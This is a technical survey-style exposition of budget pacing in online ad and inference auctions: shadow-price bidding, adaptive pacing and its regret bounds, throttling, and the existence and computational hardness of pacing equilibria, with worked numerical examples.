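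In *Autobidding with Constraints*, Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta (2019) give a bidding formula that reduces to v/μ for a value maximiser with only a budget. They prove that a bidder using the formula comes within two ad impressions of the best possible value, and overspends by at most the cost of two impressions, if and only if the auction is truthful.

The two-slot advertising example from the first section illustrates the "only if" part. Viewers click the better slot 20% of the time and the other 10%, and the rivals bid $40 and $20 per click. An advertiser that values a click at $100 and has μ = 1 bids $50, which wins the better slot under either payment rule. Under VCG it pays $6, and its gain with money counted double is 20 − 12 = 8, compared with 10 − 4 = 6 for the other slot. Under the generalised second-price rule it pays $8 and gains only 20 − 16 = 4, so it would do better in the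 other slot, where its gain is still 6.

The rule fails in a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid. The Lagrangian still replaces v with v/(1 + μ), but the bidder must then shade its bid below this reduced value, since bidding it in full would leave no gain. The best amount of shading depends on how the chance of winning rises with the bid, and it generally varies with the value.

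Suppose the highest rival bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between 4 and 8. A bidder with a reduced value k between 4 and 12 does best to bid (k + 4)/2. It bids 5 when k is 6, which is 83% of k, and 7 when k is 10, which is 70%. No single multiplier gives both bids. (If the highest rival bid were equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 8, the best bid would be k/2, so proportional bids can be optimal in special cases.)

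In the four-auction example, a first-price bidder that knew the rival bids could match them in auctions 2, 3 and 4 and earn 9. The best single multiplier is 0.5, which wins auctions 2 and 3, paying 3 and 4, and earns 7. *Efficiency of Non-Truthful Auctions in Auto-bidding with Budget Constraints* (2023) describes cases where a bidder with one multiplier either wins nothing or wins everything and exceeds its budget.

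### Where the result comes from

Uniform scaling came before the proof that it was optimal. Balseiro and colleagues trace it to 2007 work by Feldman and others. According to *Autobidding with Constraints*, that work guaranteed a constant fraction of the best possible result in any auction.

The survey *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* credits the formula v/(1 + μ) to a 2015 paper by Santiago Balseiro, Omar Besbes and Gabriel Weintraub. But *Repeated Auctions under Budget Constraints*, by Gummadi, Key and Proutiere (2016), derives essentially the same formula, and *Learning in repeated auctions* (2020) cites a 2012 version of their work.

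Gummadi and colleagues model a bidder that faces an endless series of auctions and prefers earlier gains to later ones. They first solve the problem exactly for any budget. The bidder adds to each price the future earnings it would lose by paying it, and wants the item if its value exceeds the sum. The resulting bid is generally not proportional to value. When the budget is large compared with any one price, the lost earnings are roughly the price times V′(B), the extra future gain from one more unit of money. The bid becomes v/(1 + V′(B)), so V′(B) plays the role of μ. V′(B) rises as the remaining budget B falls, so the bidder shades its bids more as it spends.

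Balseiro and Gur (2019), in *Learning in Repeated Auctions with Budgets*, drop the assumption that the bidder knows μ. Their bidder adjusts its multiplier in response to its own spending, and they prove that it does as well as any method can in the long run, whether rival bids are independent draws from one distribution or arbitrary. *Autobidding with Constraints*, published the same year, established the link with truthful auctions.

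### Is a paced bidder still truthful?

Some of this work treats the paced bidder as bidding truthfully for an item with a reduced value. *The Best of Many Worlds* derives the bid v/(1 + μ) by treating each auction as a second-price auction for an item worth that amount and relying on the auction's truthfulness. *Guiding the Recommender* (2026) similarly adjusts the valuation for the opportunity cost of the budget. Once μ is given, the bidder has no reason to report anything but its reduced value, and it doesn't need to forecast rival bids in the current auction.

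The reduced value depends on the prices in all the other auctions, because μ does. If the later rival bids rise to 7, 9 and 4, each above the bidder's value in that auction, while the four values, the budget and the first price stay the same, the bidder does best by winning auction 1 and earning 3. That takes a bid of at least 7. With the original prices, the best result required a bid below 7 in auction 1. No bid in auction 1 is best in both cases, so the budgeted bidder has no dominant strategy, and its best bid depends on prices it must predict.

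The auctioneer also learns less from a paced bid. A bidder that values an item at 10 and uses α = 0.5 bids 5, and loses to a bidder with ample funds that values the item at 6 and bids 6. The auctioneer still picks the allocation with the highest total bid, but that allocation may not have the highest total value. The word "truthful" fits value maximisers even less well, since one of them could bid 4.5 for an item worth 3 and still count as truthful.

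In a truthful auction, a bidder with a budget has to work out only μ. This is an advantage over first-price auctions, but it is much weaker than the guarantee an unbudgeted bidder has. Under this report's definitions, a paced bidder with α below 1 is shading because of its budget.

### When the assumptions fail

The derivation treats rival bids as fixed, so a losing bid cannot affect later auctions. In practice, a losing bid can set the price the winner pays, and the winner may have a budget too. Suppose the same rival bids 7 in auction 1 and 4 in auction 3, has only 7 to spend, and is the only serious competitor in both. The bidder with α = 0.68 bids 6.8 in auction 1 and loses, but the rival pays 6.8 and has just 0.2 left for auction 3. The bidder then pays 0.2 instead of 4 for the item in auction 3, and its total gain is 12.8, compared with 9 if it had bid zero in auction 1. The formula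 ignores this effect, so the best bid can depend on how much of a rival's budget a losing bid uses up.

Rivals can also change their spending on purpose. *Learning vs. Optimizing Bidders in Budgeted Auctions* considers a strategic rival that spends heavily in one phase and lightly in another. In the early phase, a budgeted bidder can't tell whether to buy now or save for cheaper auctions later, because it can't see the rival's plans. The problem changes again if all the rivals are scaling their own bids, since each bidder's multiplier then affects everyone else's prices.

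Items that are expensive relative to the budget cause a separate problem, even when rivals' bids are fixed. Suppose a bidder with a budget of 10 first meets an item worth 6 at a price of 2, and then one worth 18 at a price of 9. The best plan is to skip the first and buy the second, for a gain of 9. But the first item has the better ratio of value to price, so any multiplier high enough to win the second also wins the first. The bidder then has only 8 left, which is too little for the second item, and gains only 4. The bound of two impressions in *Autobidding with Constraints* is tiny for an advertiser that buys thousands of impressions, but useless for one with two chances to buy. Gummadi and colleagues consider budgets at least 100 times the price of one auction.

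Finally, the bidder has to know μ, and an error can greatly reduce what it earns. In the four-auction example, a multiplier of 0.65 earns 8, one short of the best, while 0.72 earns only 3 because the bidder spends nearly everything on auction 1. The gap between underbidding and overbidding would be smaller if no single item took up most of the budget. Chen, Kroer and Kumar (2023), in *The Complexity of Pacing for Second-Price Auctions*, explain that overbidding is risky in general because a bidder that spends too fast misses good bargains later in the campaign.

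Steady spending is only a rough guide to the right multiplier. In the example, the best plan spends 0, 2, 4 and 2, although the target is 2 per auction. Over thousands of similar auctions these differences would average out, which lets a bidder learn μ from its own payments.

### Auctions that close at the same time

Everything so far assumes that the bidder sees each result before it bids again. *Optimal Strategies for Bidding Agents Participating in Simultaneous Vickrey Auctions* (Gerding, Dash and colleagues, 2014) studies a bidder that can bid in several second-price auctions that end at the same time. The items are equally good, and a second one is worth nothing to the bidder. Every other bidder takes part in only one auction and bids truthfully.

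Truthful bidding isn't optimal here even without a budget, because the bidder might win twice and pay for an item it can't use. The best bid in each auction is the bidder's value times the probability of losing all the others. Suppose there are two auctions, each with one rival whose value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best bid in both is v/(1 + v). A bidder with a value of 0.4 bids about 0.29 in each, and one with a value of 0.8 bids about 0.44, so the bids aren't proportional to value.

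Since the bidder might win every auction at a price close to its own bid, Gerding and colleagues require the bids to add up to no more than the hard budget. They prove that any budget binds once there are enough auctions, because the bids that would be best without a budget eventually add up to more than any fixed amount, even though each bid shrinks towards zero.

They prove that when the budget is no larger than the value, it is best to put the entire budget into a single auction if the probability density of the highest rival bid is convex and starts at zero. Both conditions hold when each auction has five rivals with values spread evenly between 0 and 1. With a value and a budget of 0.8, bidding 0.8 in one auction then gains about 0.044 on average, while bidding 0.4 in each of two gains about 0.009. With only one rival per auction, the density doesn't start at zero, and splitting the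 budget is better. Bidding 0.4 in each of two auctions then gains 0.352 on average, compared with 0.32 from a single bid of 0.8.

If the budget is larger than the value but still binds, the best bids can differ between auctions for identical items. Gerding and colleagues calculate the best bids for four auctions with five rivals each and a budget of 0.8. For some intermediate values, the bidder should place several equal high bids, at most one lower bid, and zero in any remaining auctions. A single pacing multiplier would instead give the same bid in every auction. The best bids differ because the budget must cover the worst case across all the auctions at once, and because winning one item makes the others worthless.

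## Learning the bid scale from observed payments

A bidder with one budget for many truthful auctions needs only one number, the shadow price μ, but μ depends on prices the bidder hasn't seen yet. Adaptive pacing finds μ during the bidding. The bidder starts with a guess and, after each auction, compares the payment with its target spend γ and corrects the guess slightly.

### The update rule

The bidder chooses a step size η, which is a small positive number, and usually starts with μ = 0. In every auction it does three things:

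1. It bids v/(1 + μ), or its remaining budget if that is smaller.
2. It observes its payment p, which is 0 if it loses.
3. It replaces μ with μ + η(p − γ), or with 0 if the result is negative.

Suppose γ is 2, η is 0.1, and the budget covers hundreds of auctions. The first three go as follows.

| Auction | μ before | Value | Bid | Highest rival bid | Payment | μ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
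| 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 6 | 4.29 | 5 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 8 | 6.67 | 4 | 4 | 0.4 |

In auction 2 the bidder loses an item it could have bought at a gain of 1, because with μ at 0.4 it treats a price of 5 as 7, which is more than the item is worth to it. Whether losing the item was a mistake depends on the later auctions.

The rule adjusts bids according to how much the bidder spent, so a cheap win counts as underspending. If the bidder had won at a price of 1, μ would have fallen by 0.1 and its next bid would have been a larger share of its value. Stanford GSB's *Where the Bidding Never Stops* (2019), a plain-language account of Balseiro and Gur's work, describes the rule as lowering the next bid after a win and raising it after a loss, which fits the table but isn't quite right in general.

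The update also keeps the bidder from running out of money long before the end. If no value is above 10, a bidder with μ = 4 bids at most 10/5 = 2, which is its target spending per auction, so μ can't rise any further. Each unit of overspending adds 0.1 to μ, so the bidder is never more than 40 over its target, or 20 auctions' worth of spending. *Budget Pacing in Repeated Auctions* (Gaitonde, Li and colleagues, 2022) restates Balseiro and Gur's general bound, which allows for one more large purchase and comes to 25 auctions here. The bidder therefore has money until the last 25 auctions, whatever its rivals do.

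### Why the payment is enough feedback

In the derivation of the bid v/(1 + μ), the Lagrangian L had a largest possible value for each μ. Call it D(μ):

D(μ) = μB + Σ max{vₜ − (1 + μ)dₜ, 0}.

D(μ) is never less than what the bidder can earn within its budget. The right μ is the one that minimizes D(μ), and finding it is the dual problem.

One auction contributes μγ + max{v − (1 + μ)d, 0} to D. The slope of this term in μ is γ − d if the bidder wins and γ if it loses. In both cases the slope equals γ − p, the target minus the bidder's own payment, so a losing bidder doesn't need to learn the price that beat it.

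After each auction, the bidder takes a small gradient descent step on D by subtracting η(γ − p) from μ. The method is stochastic because one auction gives only a noisy estimate of the average slope. D is convex, so the bidder cannot get stuck at a local minimum that is not also a global minimum.

In the earlier example of four auctions and a budget of 8, D falls from 12 at μ = 0 to 9 at μ = 3/7, stays there until μ = 1/2, and rises to 10 at μ = 1. The minimum, 9, equals what the best plan earned. At μ = 0, a bidder without a spending cap would pay 15 in total, so the slope is 8 − 15 = −7 and μ should rise.

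The argument requires a truthful auction, where bidding v/(1 + μ) is the best response to a given μ. Gaitonde and colleagues show that in other auctions the rule is still gradient descent, but on an artificial function whose slope is γ minus the expected payment. This function is lowest at the multiplier where the expected payment equals the target γ. In a first-price auction, the rule therefore finds the multiplier that uses up the budget, but another multiplier may earn more.

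### Guarantees in a stable market

The usual benchmark is the best result a bidder could have achieved by knowing every value and rival bid in advance. Balseiro and Gur proved in *Learning in Repeated Auctions with Budgets* that adaptive pacing has regret of order √T against this benchmark in second-price auctions when values and rival bids are independent draws from a fixed distribution. According to Gaitonde and colleagues, the proof needed extra convexity assumptions, which *The Best of Many Worlds* later removed while extending the result to truthful auctions generally.

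Regret of order √T grows more slowly than the number of auctions, T. If the constant were 1, regret would be 100 over 10,000 auctions and 1,000 over a million, or 0.01 and 0.001 per auction. The step size also has to shrink as T grows, roughly as 1/√T. A large step corrects a bad guess quickly but keeps μ swinging around the right value, as in the three-auction table.

Part of this loss is due to luck. *Dynamic Budget Throttling in Repeated Second-Price Auctions* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a bidder always has a value of 1, the highest rival bid is 1/3 or 2/3 with equal chances, and γ is 1/2. On average, truthful bidding costs exactly the target and gains 1/2 per auction, or 50 over 100 auctions. If 60 of the 100 auctions have a rival bid of 1/3, the bidder wins every auction and gains 53.3. If only 40 do, it can't afford to win them all, and even with hindsight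 it gains only 45. These two outcomes are equally likely, and their average gain is 49.2, which is less than 50. The number of cheap auctions typically differs from its average by order √T, so the average shortfall is of that order too. No bidding rule can avoid this shortfall when the benchmark has to meet its budget only on average.

Gaitonde and colleagues prove a weaker bound, of order T^(3/4), for a much wider class of auctions. In these auctions, when a higher bid wins more, each additional unit costs at least as much as the old bid. First-price, second-price and generalised second-price auctions all meet this condition. The bound covers both utility and value maximisers, provided value maximisers don't bid above their values. The proof also assumes that expected spending changes smoothly with the multiplier and that a truthful bidder would always spend at least some minimum on average.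 Over a million auctions, T^(3/4) is about 31,600, compared with 1,000 for √T.

The benchmark is also weaker because it is the single multiplier that spends the budget exactly, which is not necessarily the best policy in a first-price auction.

Gaitonde and colleagues simulated bidding on data from Microsoft's Bing advertising platform, covering about 2.4 million auctions from one week in April 2022. All campaigns that took part in at least 1,000 auctions used the pacing rule simultaneously. The researchers measured regret against the best fixed multiplier in hindsight and fitted a power of T to it. The exponent was about 0.58 for utility maximisers and 0.57 for value maximisers in second-price auctions, and 0.54 for value maximisers in first-price auctions.

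These figures are much closer to √T than to T^(3/4), even though no theorem guarantees low regret when all bidders are learning. But the researchers created longer runs by repeating random samples from the same week up to 100 times, which makes the market more stable than it would be over 100 real weeks. They also tuned the step sizes and gave each campaign a sensible starting multiplier.

The simulations compared several update rules. A rule that raises or lowers μ by a fixed percentage had clearly higher regret. Adam, a self-tuning form of gradient descent, had a lower regret exponent in second-price auctions, but higher regret at the campaign lengths in the data.

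### Spend or save

None of these guarantees holds against arbitrary rivals. Suppose a bidder values every item at 6 and has a budget of 100 for 100 auctions. The highest rival bid is 4 in the first 50 auctions. In the last 50 it is either 2 or 7, and the bidder can't tell which is coming.

If the later price is 2, the best plan is to save everything, buy 50 items at 2 and gain 200. If it is 7, the best plan is to spend everything early, buy 25 items at 4 and gain 50. A bidder that spends s in the first half gains less than the best plan by 1.5s in the first case and by 50 − s/2 in the second. The best compromise is to spend 25 early, which leaves it 37.5 short either way. Randomising doesn't help, because only the average amount spent early matters. With ten times as many auctions and ten times the budget, the shortfall is 375, so regret grows in proportion to T.

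*Adversarial Bandits with Knapsacks* proves that the same obstacle rules out low regret in a broad class of learning problems with a limited resource. In the example, regret is just as large against the weaker benchmark of the best fixed multiplier, because in each case some fixed multiplier matches the best plan.

Many other online learning problems allow regret of order √T even against an adversary. Balseiro, Kumar and colleagues (2023) point out in *Robust Budget Pacing with a Single Sample* that bidding under a budget is different. Money spent early leaves less for later bids, whereas a poor choice in an ordinary problem affects only the round in which it is made.

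A bidding method can still guarantee a share of the best result in hindsight. Chen and colleagues restate Balseiro and Gur's result that, over a long run, adaptive pacing earns a share of at least γ divided by the highest possible value. No bidding method can guarantee a larger share. With γ = 1 and a highest value of 6, the guarantee is only one sixth. In the example, the same bidder would do considerably better by spending exactly 1 per auction. It would gain 125 out of a possible 200 if the later price were 2, and 25 out of 50 if it were 7.

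Another response is to choose a benchmark that doesn't require foresight. Gaitonde and colleagues compare the learner with a "perfect pacing sequence", the multipliers that would make expected spending equal γ in every auction. In the example, these multipliers would gain 125 or 25. The regret bound depends on how far the perfect multiplier moves in total. A single sudden change in the market adds to that total only once, but constant drift can make the bound useless. *Autobidders with Budget and ROI Constraints* (2023) extends the approach to bidders that also have a return-on-investment limit. *A New Benchmark for Online Learning with Budget-Balancing Constraints* (2025) compares the learner with strategies whose spending is close to a pattern that never uses more than 1/T of the budget at one step. It proves that regret against this benchmark can grow more slowly than T. However, a learner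 can have low regret against either benchmark and still miss most of what saving would have earned.

If the market changes predictably, such as over the days of a week, the bidder can do better by using past data. Balseiro and colleagues let the distribution of values and rival bids differ in every auction, but assume that the bidder has one past observation for each. Their method first finds the μ that would have used up the budget on the past data. It then calculates what a bidder with that μ would have spent in each past auction, and uses those amounts as targets in place of the constant γ. In the example, if the later price was 2 last time, the targets would be 0 in the first half and 2 in the second. The bidder would save its budget for the second half and gain close to 200 if the pattern repeated.

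Their bidder still adjusts μ as it goes, which matters when the past only roughly resembles the present. Balseiro and colleagues show that a bidder that keeps the old μ can fail badly after a small shift in the market, while one that adjusts μ to follow the targets gets worse only gradually. When the past and present distributions match, regret is of order √T, apart from logarithmic factors. Earlier work needed about T log T observations for each auction, which for weekly data would mean many months of records.

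### An autobidder for inference auctions

Harris and colleagues apply the pacing rule to a multi-item VCG auction in which users bid for faster service from a language model. When a server is busy, requests wait in a queue, and the platform sorts them in batches.

The software that runs the model can reuse its work on a prompt when the next prompt begins with the same text, such as a long document, but only while that work is still in memory. The platform therefore groups requests with the same opening into branches of a tree and finishes each branch before starting another. Bids decide only the order of the branches. Sorting requests purely by bid would break up the branches, and in tests with a 32-billion-parameter model it made the average wait for the first word 2.4 times as long on one kind of workload and 12 times as long on another.

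Each user bids to move a request from the back of the batch to the front, and pays proportionally for partial moves. At each fork in the tree, the platform serves the branch with the highest average bid first. Harris and colleagues prove that this order maximizes total reported value among orders that keep the branches together.

Suppose A has a stand-alone request worth 8, while B and C ask about the same document and value first place in the queue at 9 and 1. The shared branch has an average bid of 5, so A goes first, then B, then C. First place is worth the full bid, second place half of it, and third place nothing, so B gets 4.5 and C gets 0. If A had bid zero, B and C would have gone first and second, for a total of 9 + 0.5 = 9.5. A's VCG payment is therefore 9.5 − 4.5 = 5.

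If A has a budget and μ = 0.5, it bids 5.33, still goes first and still pays 5. If μ = 0.7, it bids 4.71, goes last and pays nothing. Both outcomes are right for A, whose value is 8, because the payment of 5 counts as 7.5 in the first case and 8.5 in the second. Using the same μ for all of a user's requests makes learning much simpler than in auctions where winners of several units pay their own bids, which Golrezaei and Sahoo study in *Learning to Bid in Discriminatory Auctions with Budget Constraints*. The number of possible bid combinations in their auctions grows exponentially with the number of units a bidder wants, and the learning method has to use a shortest-path algorithm to find the best one.

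The autobidder's update is the same as in the second-price case, except that p is now the user's total payment for the batch. If the user's bids total more than the remaining budget, the autobidder bids zero. This keeps the user within budget because no request can gain more than a full move to the front, so the user's payment can't exceed the sum of its bids. Cutting each bid separately would be riskier, since it would change the relative bids for different requests.

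Zero bids can leave money unspent, although they don't stop the user's requests from being served. Suppose a user has 10 left and its scaled bids add up to 12, although it would probably pay only 3. Because the bids exceed the remaining budget, the autobidder bids zero and pays nothing, so μ falls and the next bids are larger relative to the values. Unless a batch with lower values arrives, the user may never spend its last 10.

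Harris and colleagues prove that the autobidder's regret is of order √T against the best bids in hindsight within the same budget. These bids can vary freely between batches and needn't come from a single multiplier. The theorem requires independent draws from one unknown distribution, a cap on the number of requests and on their values, a step size of order 1/√T, and a sufficiently long run.

The proof treats each batch as a choice among the combinations of priority and payment that the user's possible bids would produce, with rival bids fixed. Because the auction is truthful, a bid of v/(1 + μ) selects the combination with the highest value minus (1 + μ) times the payment. A general method for allocating a limited resource would make the same choice, so the regret bound that Balseiro, Haihao Lu and Vahab Mirrokni proved for it applies. The two methods can differ once the budget is nearly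 spent, but the proof shows that this final stretch is too short to matter.

The bound is loose for short runs. For a user with at most five requests per batch, each worth at most 2, and a target spend of 2, the formula in the proof bounds the regret over T batches by 158√T + 50. The user can't gain more than 10 per batch, so the bound is uninformative for runs shorter than about 260 batches. At 10,000 batches the bound is 16% of the maximum total gain, and at a million it is 1.6%.

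Harris and colleagues also simulated 60 batches of 256 requests in which half the users paced and half bid truthfully. Paced spending was above the target at first, while μ was small, and below it once μ had grown. Total value fell by roughly a tenth. The simulation didn't measure regret, so it doesn't test the theorem.

### Sitting out some auctions

A bidder can also control its spending by throttling, which means bidding its true value but entering only some auctions. Chen and colleagues note that Facebook, Google, LinkedIn and Yahoo have used it. Throttling suits advertisers who don't let a platform change their bids, and bidding its true value can also show an advertiser how competitive it is in a new part of the market.

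Throttling does not preserve truthful bidding, because skipping an auction is the same as bidding zero in it. It also gives up the chance to buy only at low prices. Suppose a bidder always has a value of 10, the highest rival bid is 2 or 8 with equal chances, and the budget per auction, γ, is 1. A paced bid of 5 wins only when the rival bid is 2, so it spends 1 per auction on average and gains 4. A throttled bidder bids 10 in each auction it enters and pays 5 on average, so it can enter only one in five and gains 1 per auction. It cannot close this gap of 3 per auction by learning.

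Chen and colleagues prove that such a gap typically arises, and grows in proportion to T, when the budget binds and values and rival bids are independent draws. The gap disappears if the rival bid never changes, because the bidder then has no cheaper auctions to choose.

The throttling algorithm keeps a multiplier much like μ and updates it by nearly the same rule. It enters an auction if the expected gain is at least the multiplier times the expected payment. To estimate the gain and payment, the bidder needs to see the highest rival bid in every auction it enters, including those it loses, while a paced bidder needs only its own payments. The algorithm's regret is of order √(T log T) relative to the best throttling strategy, which often earns far less than pacing can.

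If the values are arbitrary but rival bids are still independent draws, throttling guarantees the same share of the best result as pacing. If rival bids are arbitrary too, throttling guarantees no share, because a throttled bidder may enter when prices are high and stay out when they are low. Pacing limits the price the bidder can pay.

### Planning ahead in spectrum auctions

Khaledi and Abouzeid instead model bidding by wireless operators, who earn income from each channel they win, as a Markov decision process. In this model, a bidder's situation, including its remaining money, changes with each decision. For each situation, the bidder works out the best bid by considering both the immediate gain and what it could earn later with the money it would have left.

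In the two-round example, winning the first channel means paying 5 and missing a gain of 4 in the second round. The total of 9 is more than the channel's value of 6, so the operator should let it go. Adaptive pacing starting at μ = 0 would bid 6 and win it. The pacing rule adjusts μ from observed payments, but two rounds are too few for it to correct this mistake.

This planning requires the operator to know how rivals are likely to bid. Khaledi and Abouzeid characterise the best strategy when rival bids are independent draws from one distribution. They then treat the rivals as players whose behaviour can change with the situation, and use reinforcement learning, in which the operator improves its bids by trial and error from its own observations. In their simulations, the learned bids earned more than truthful ones. Truthful bidding is easier to beat than the best result in hindsight, particularly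 in a setting where it can waste most of the budget.

The main drawback of this approach is that it needs a lot of experience. A simple learner that distinguishes 50 levels of remaining money, 20 values and 20 possible bids has 20,000 combinations to evaluate, and must try many of them repeatedly. Adaptive pacing learns only one number, which suits a campaign of thousands of small purchases. Planning is more useful when there are few rounds, each purchase uses a large part of the budget, and winning affects later income.

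## When all bidders adjust their bids at once

A bidder that learns μ from its own payments has a fixed target only if its rivals' bids follow a stable pattern. When every bidder paces, each bidder's multiplier affects the prices the others pay, so the right μ for one bidder changes whenever another adjusts.

A cut in one bidder's multiplier can lower or raise another's. Suppose bidder A cuts its multiplier. Bidder B may then win items that used to go to A, spend more, and have to cut its own multiplier. Or A may have been the runner-up on items that B already wins, in which case B pays less for them and can bid higher. B's reaction changes A's prices in turn. Conitzer, Kroer and colleagues (2019), in *Multiplicative Pacing Equilibria in Auction Markets*, point out that because the effects go in both directions, it isn't obvious that any set of multipliers could suit every bidder at once.

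Most research on this question looks at many second-price auctions, one for each item, where each bidder has a single budget for all of them. If a bidder's value for several items is the sum of its values for each, these auctions together are equivalent to one VCG auction.

### Pacing equilibrium

A pacing equilibrium consists of a multiplier between 0 and 1 for every bidder and an allocation of the items that together meet four conditions:

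1. Only a bidder with the highest scaled bid on an item gets any of it.
2. The auctioneer allocates the whole of every item that attracts a positive bid.
3. No bidder spends more than its budget.
4. A bidder with money left over has a multiplier of 1.

Winners pay the second-highest scaled bid. Tied bidders can share an item, which makes sense if the item represents thousands of similar ad impressions.

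When bidders tie for an item, the way they split it matters. Chen and colleagues, in their paper on the complexity of pacing, give an example with one item and two bidders. The first has unlimited money, values the item at 1 and bids 1. The second values it at 10 and has a budget of 1/4. If the second bidder's multiplier is below 0.1, it wins nothing and keeps its money, which breaks condition 4. If its multiplier is above 0.1, it wins the item and owes 1, which is more than its budget. At exactly 0.1 the two tie, and an even split would cost the second bidder 1/2, which is still too much. The only equilibrium gives it a quarter of the item. Conitzer and colleagues prove that every market of this kind has at least one pacing equilibrium if ties can be split as needed.

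In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. A pacing equilibrium comes close to this for utility maximisers, because each multiplier is a best response to the rivals' bids. The two can differ because, as noted earlier, a losing bid can exhaust a rival's budget. If the platform then drops that rival from some auctions, the bidder may profit from the lower prices, in which case the pacing equilibrium isn't a Nash equilibrium. If the platform leaves the rival's bids in place, the pacing equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium.

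### One market with two equilibria

A pacing equilibrium need not be unique. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with three bidders and four items.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 | 100 | 1 | 99 | 100 | 1 |
| Bidder 2 | 1 | 100 | 99 | 0 | 1 |
| Bidder 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Bidders 1 and 2 have tiny budgets compared with their values. In equilibrium, one bids its true values and the other bids a hundredth of its true values, and either bidder can be the one that bids truthfully.

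| | Bidder 1 bids its values | Bidder 2 bids its values |
|---|---|---|
| Multipliers of bidders 1, 2 and 3 | 1, 0.01 and 1 | 0.01, 1 and 1 |
| Bidder 1 wins | items 1 and 3 for 0.01 + 0.99 | item 1 for 1 |
| Bidder 2 wins | item 2 for 1 | items 2 and 3 for 0.01 + 0.99 |
| Bidder 3 wins | item 4 for 100 | item 4 for 1 |
| Revenue | 102 | 3 |
| Total value | 399 | 399 |

Each outcome is self-sustaining. If bidder 1 bids its values, it raises the price of item 2 to 1, which uses up bidder 2's budget and keeps bidder 2's multiplier at 0.01. Bidder 2's low bids then keep items 1 and 3 cheap enough for bidder 1 to afford both. The whole difference in revenue comes from item 4. Bidder 3 wins that item in both outcomes and pays bidder 1's bid, which is 100 when bidder 1 bids its values and 1 when it doesn't.

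In this example the equilibria differ in revenue but not in total value. In another of their examples, revenue is 3.01 in both equilibria, but total value is 10,399 in one and 499.99 in the other. One bidder values an item at 10,000 and has a budget of 0.01. It gets the whole item if the price is 0.01, but only a hundredth of it if a rival's higher multiplier raises the price to 1.

Conitzer and colleagues also searched for multiple equilibria in several families of small random markets and very rarely found them. It is unclear how often real markets have more than one. Finding the equilibrium with the highest revenue or total value is NP-hard, so a platform with a large market can't expect to compute it and steer bidders towards it.

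### Best responses that cycle

If bidders take turns switching to their best multiplier given the others' current bids, the process can cycle, as Conitzer and colleagues show in an example with three bidders and six items. Bidder 1 has a budget of 60, bidder 2 has a budget of 1,300, and bidder 3 has an unlimited budget and always bids its values. All three start with a multiplier of 1.

1. Bidder 2 would owe 1,928 at its true values, including 1,300 for item 2, where bidder 1 is the runner-up. It cuts its multiplier to about 0.2 and keeps only item 2.
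2. Bidder 2's cut lowers the price of item 3 from about 300 to 60. Bidder 1 had been spending its 60 on items 1 and 5, but item 3 is now better value, so it cuts its multiplier to about 0.49 and puts its whole budget there.
3. Bidder 1's cut lowers the price of item 2 from 1,300 to 635. Bidder 2 can now afford everything it wins at its true values, for about 1,200, and goes back to a multiplier of 1.
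4. The price of item 3 returns to about 300. Bidder 1 goes back to items 1 and 5 and a multiplier of 1, which puts the price of item 2 back at 1,300.

All the bidders are now back where they started. The market has an equilibrium, with multipliers of about 0.91, 0.998 and 1, but the bidders never reach it this way. Adaptive pacing damps swings like these by moving in small steps instead of jumping to the best response. The question is whether small steps, or any other method, can reliably find an equilibrium.

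### How hard an equilibrium is to find

Chen and colleagues answer this for the worst case by proving that the problem is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution because a path through a huge graph must end at one, though the path may be too long to follow in practice. A problem is PPAD-complete if it is in the class and a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every other problem in the class. The best-known example is finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game, for which no one has found a fast method despite decades of work.

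The result also covers approximate equilibria, in which a paced bidder may leave a small part of its budget unspent and a bid close to the highest may win. Unless every problem in PPAD can be solved quickly, no method of adjusting bids can quickly reach even an approximate equilibrium in every market. This limit applies to the adaptive pacing rule of Balseiro and Gur when all bidders use it. The result contradicts a 2007 conjecture by Christian Borgs and others, who had proved that a similar process converges efficiently in first-price auctions and expected the same in second-price auctions.

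The approximation in that proof becomes stricter as the number of bidders grows, so a cruder one might have been easy to find. *Constant Inapproximability of Pacing Equilibria in Second-Price Auctions* (Chen and Li, 2025) shows that finding an equilibrium is still PPAD-hard when paced bidders may leave any fixed share below one third of their budgets unspent, even if nobody bids on more than four items.

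The proof builds a logic circuit out of bidders. Its simplest part, a NOT gate, shows what makes second-price markets difficult. Bidder U values an item at 1 and bidder V values it at 1,000, so V always wins it and pays U's bid, which equals U's multiplier. V has a budget of 100.7 and also wants a second item, which it values at 200 and on which a rich rival always bids 100.

- If U's multiplier is 0.5, V can buy both items for 100.5 and has money left over, so its multiplier must be 1.
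- If U's multiplier is 1, the two items cost 101, which V can't afford. V's multiplier must then be exactly 0.5, where it ties with the rich rival and takes just enough of the second item to use up its budget.

V's multiplier therefore falls as U's rises. If three such bidders form a ring, each paying a price set by the one before, the only equilibrium has all three multipliers at 0.7. But if all three multipliers start at 1 and the bidders keep switching to their best responses at the same time, the multipliers alternate between 1 and 0.5 forever.

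*Tight Inapproximability of Pacing and Throttling Equilibria in Second-Price Auctions* (Liu, August 2026) closed the remaining gap by showing that the problem is PPAD-hard for every fixed tolerance below 100%. It is hard even if paced bidders may leave 99% of their budgets unspent. At 100% the fourth condition disappears and the problem is trivial, because everyone can bid zero. The same threshold applies to throttling, in which bidders control their spending by skipping auctions. Both problems are hard even when only two bidders are interested in each item, though the number of items each bidder wants in these hard cases grows as the tolerance approaches 100%.

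These are worst-case results about markets designed to be difficult. Liu also notes that fast exact methods exist for markets with a fixed number of bidders or a fixed number of items.

### Multipliers as a free choice

In a pacing equilibrium, the fourth condition sets each bidder's multiplier according to its budget. In *Nash Equilibria in Auctions with Pacing Strategies* (September 2026), Filos-Ratsikas, Kokkalis and Latifian study bidders that have no budgets and choose whatever multiplier earns them the most. Their auctions are first-price, so the winner pays its own bid. They look for a pure Nash equilibrium, in which each bidder uses one multiplier rather than randomising.

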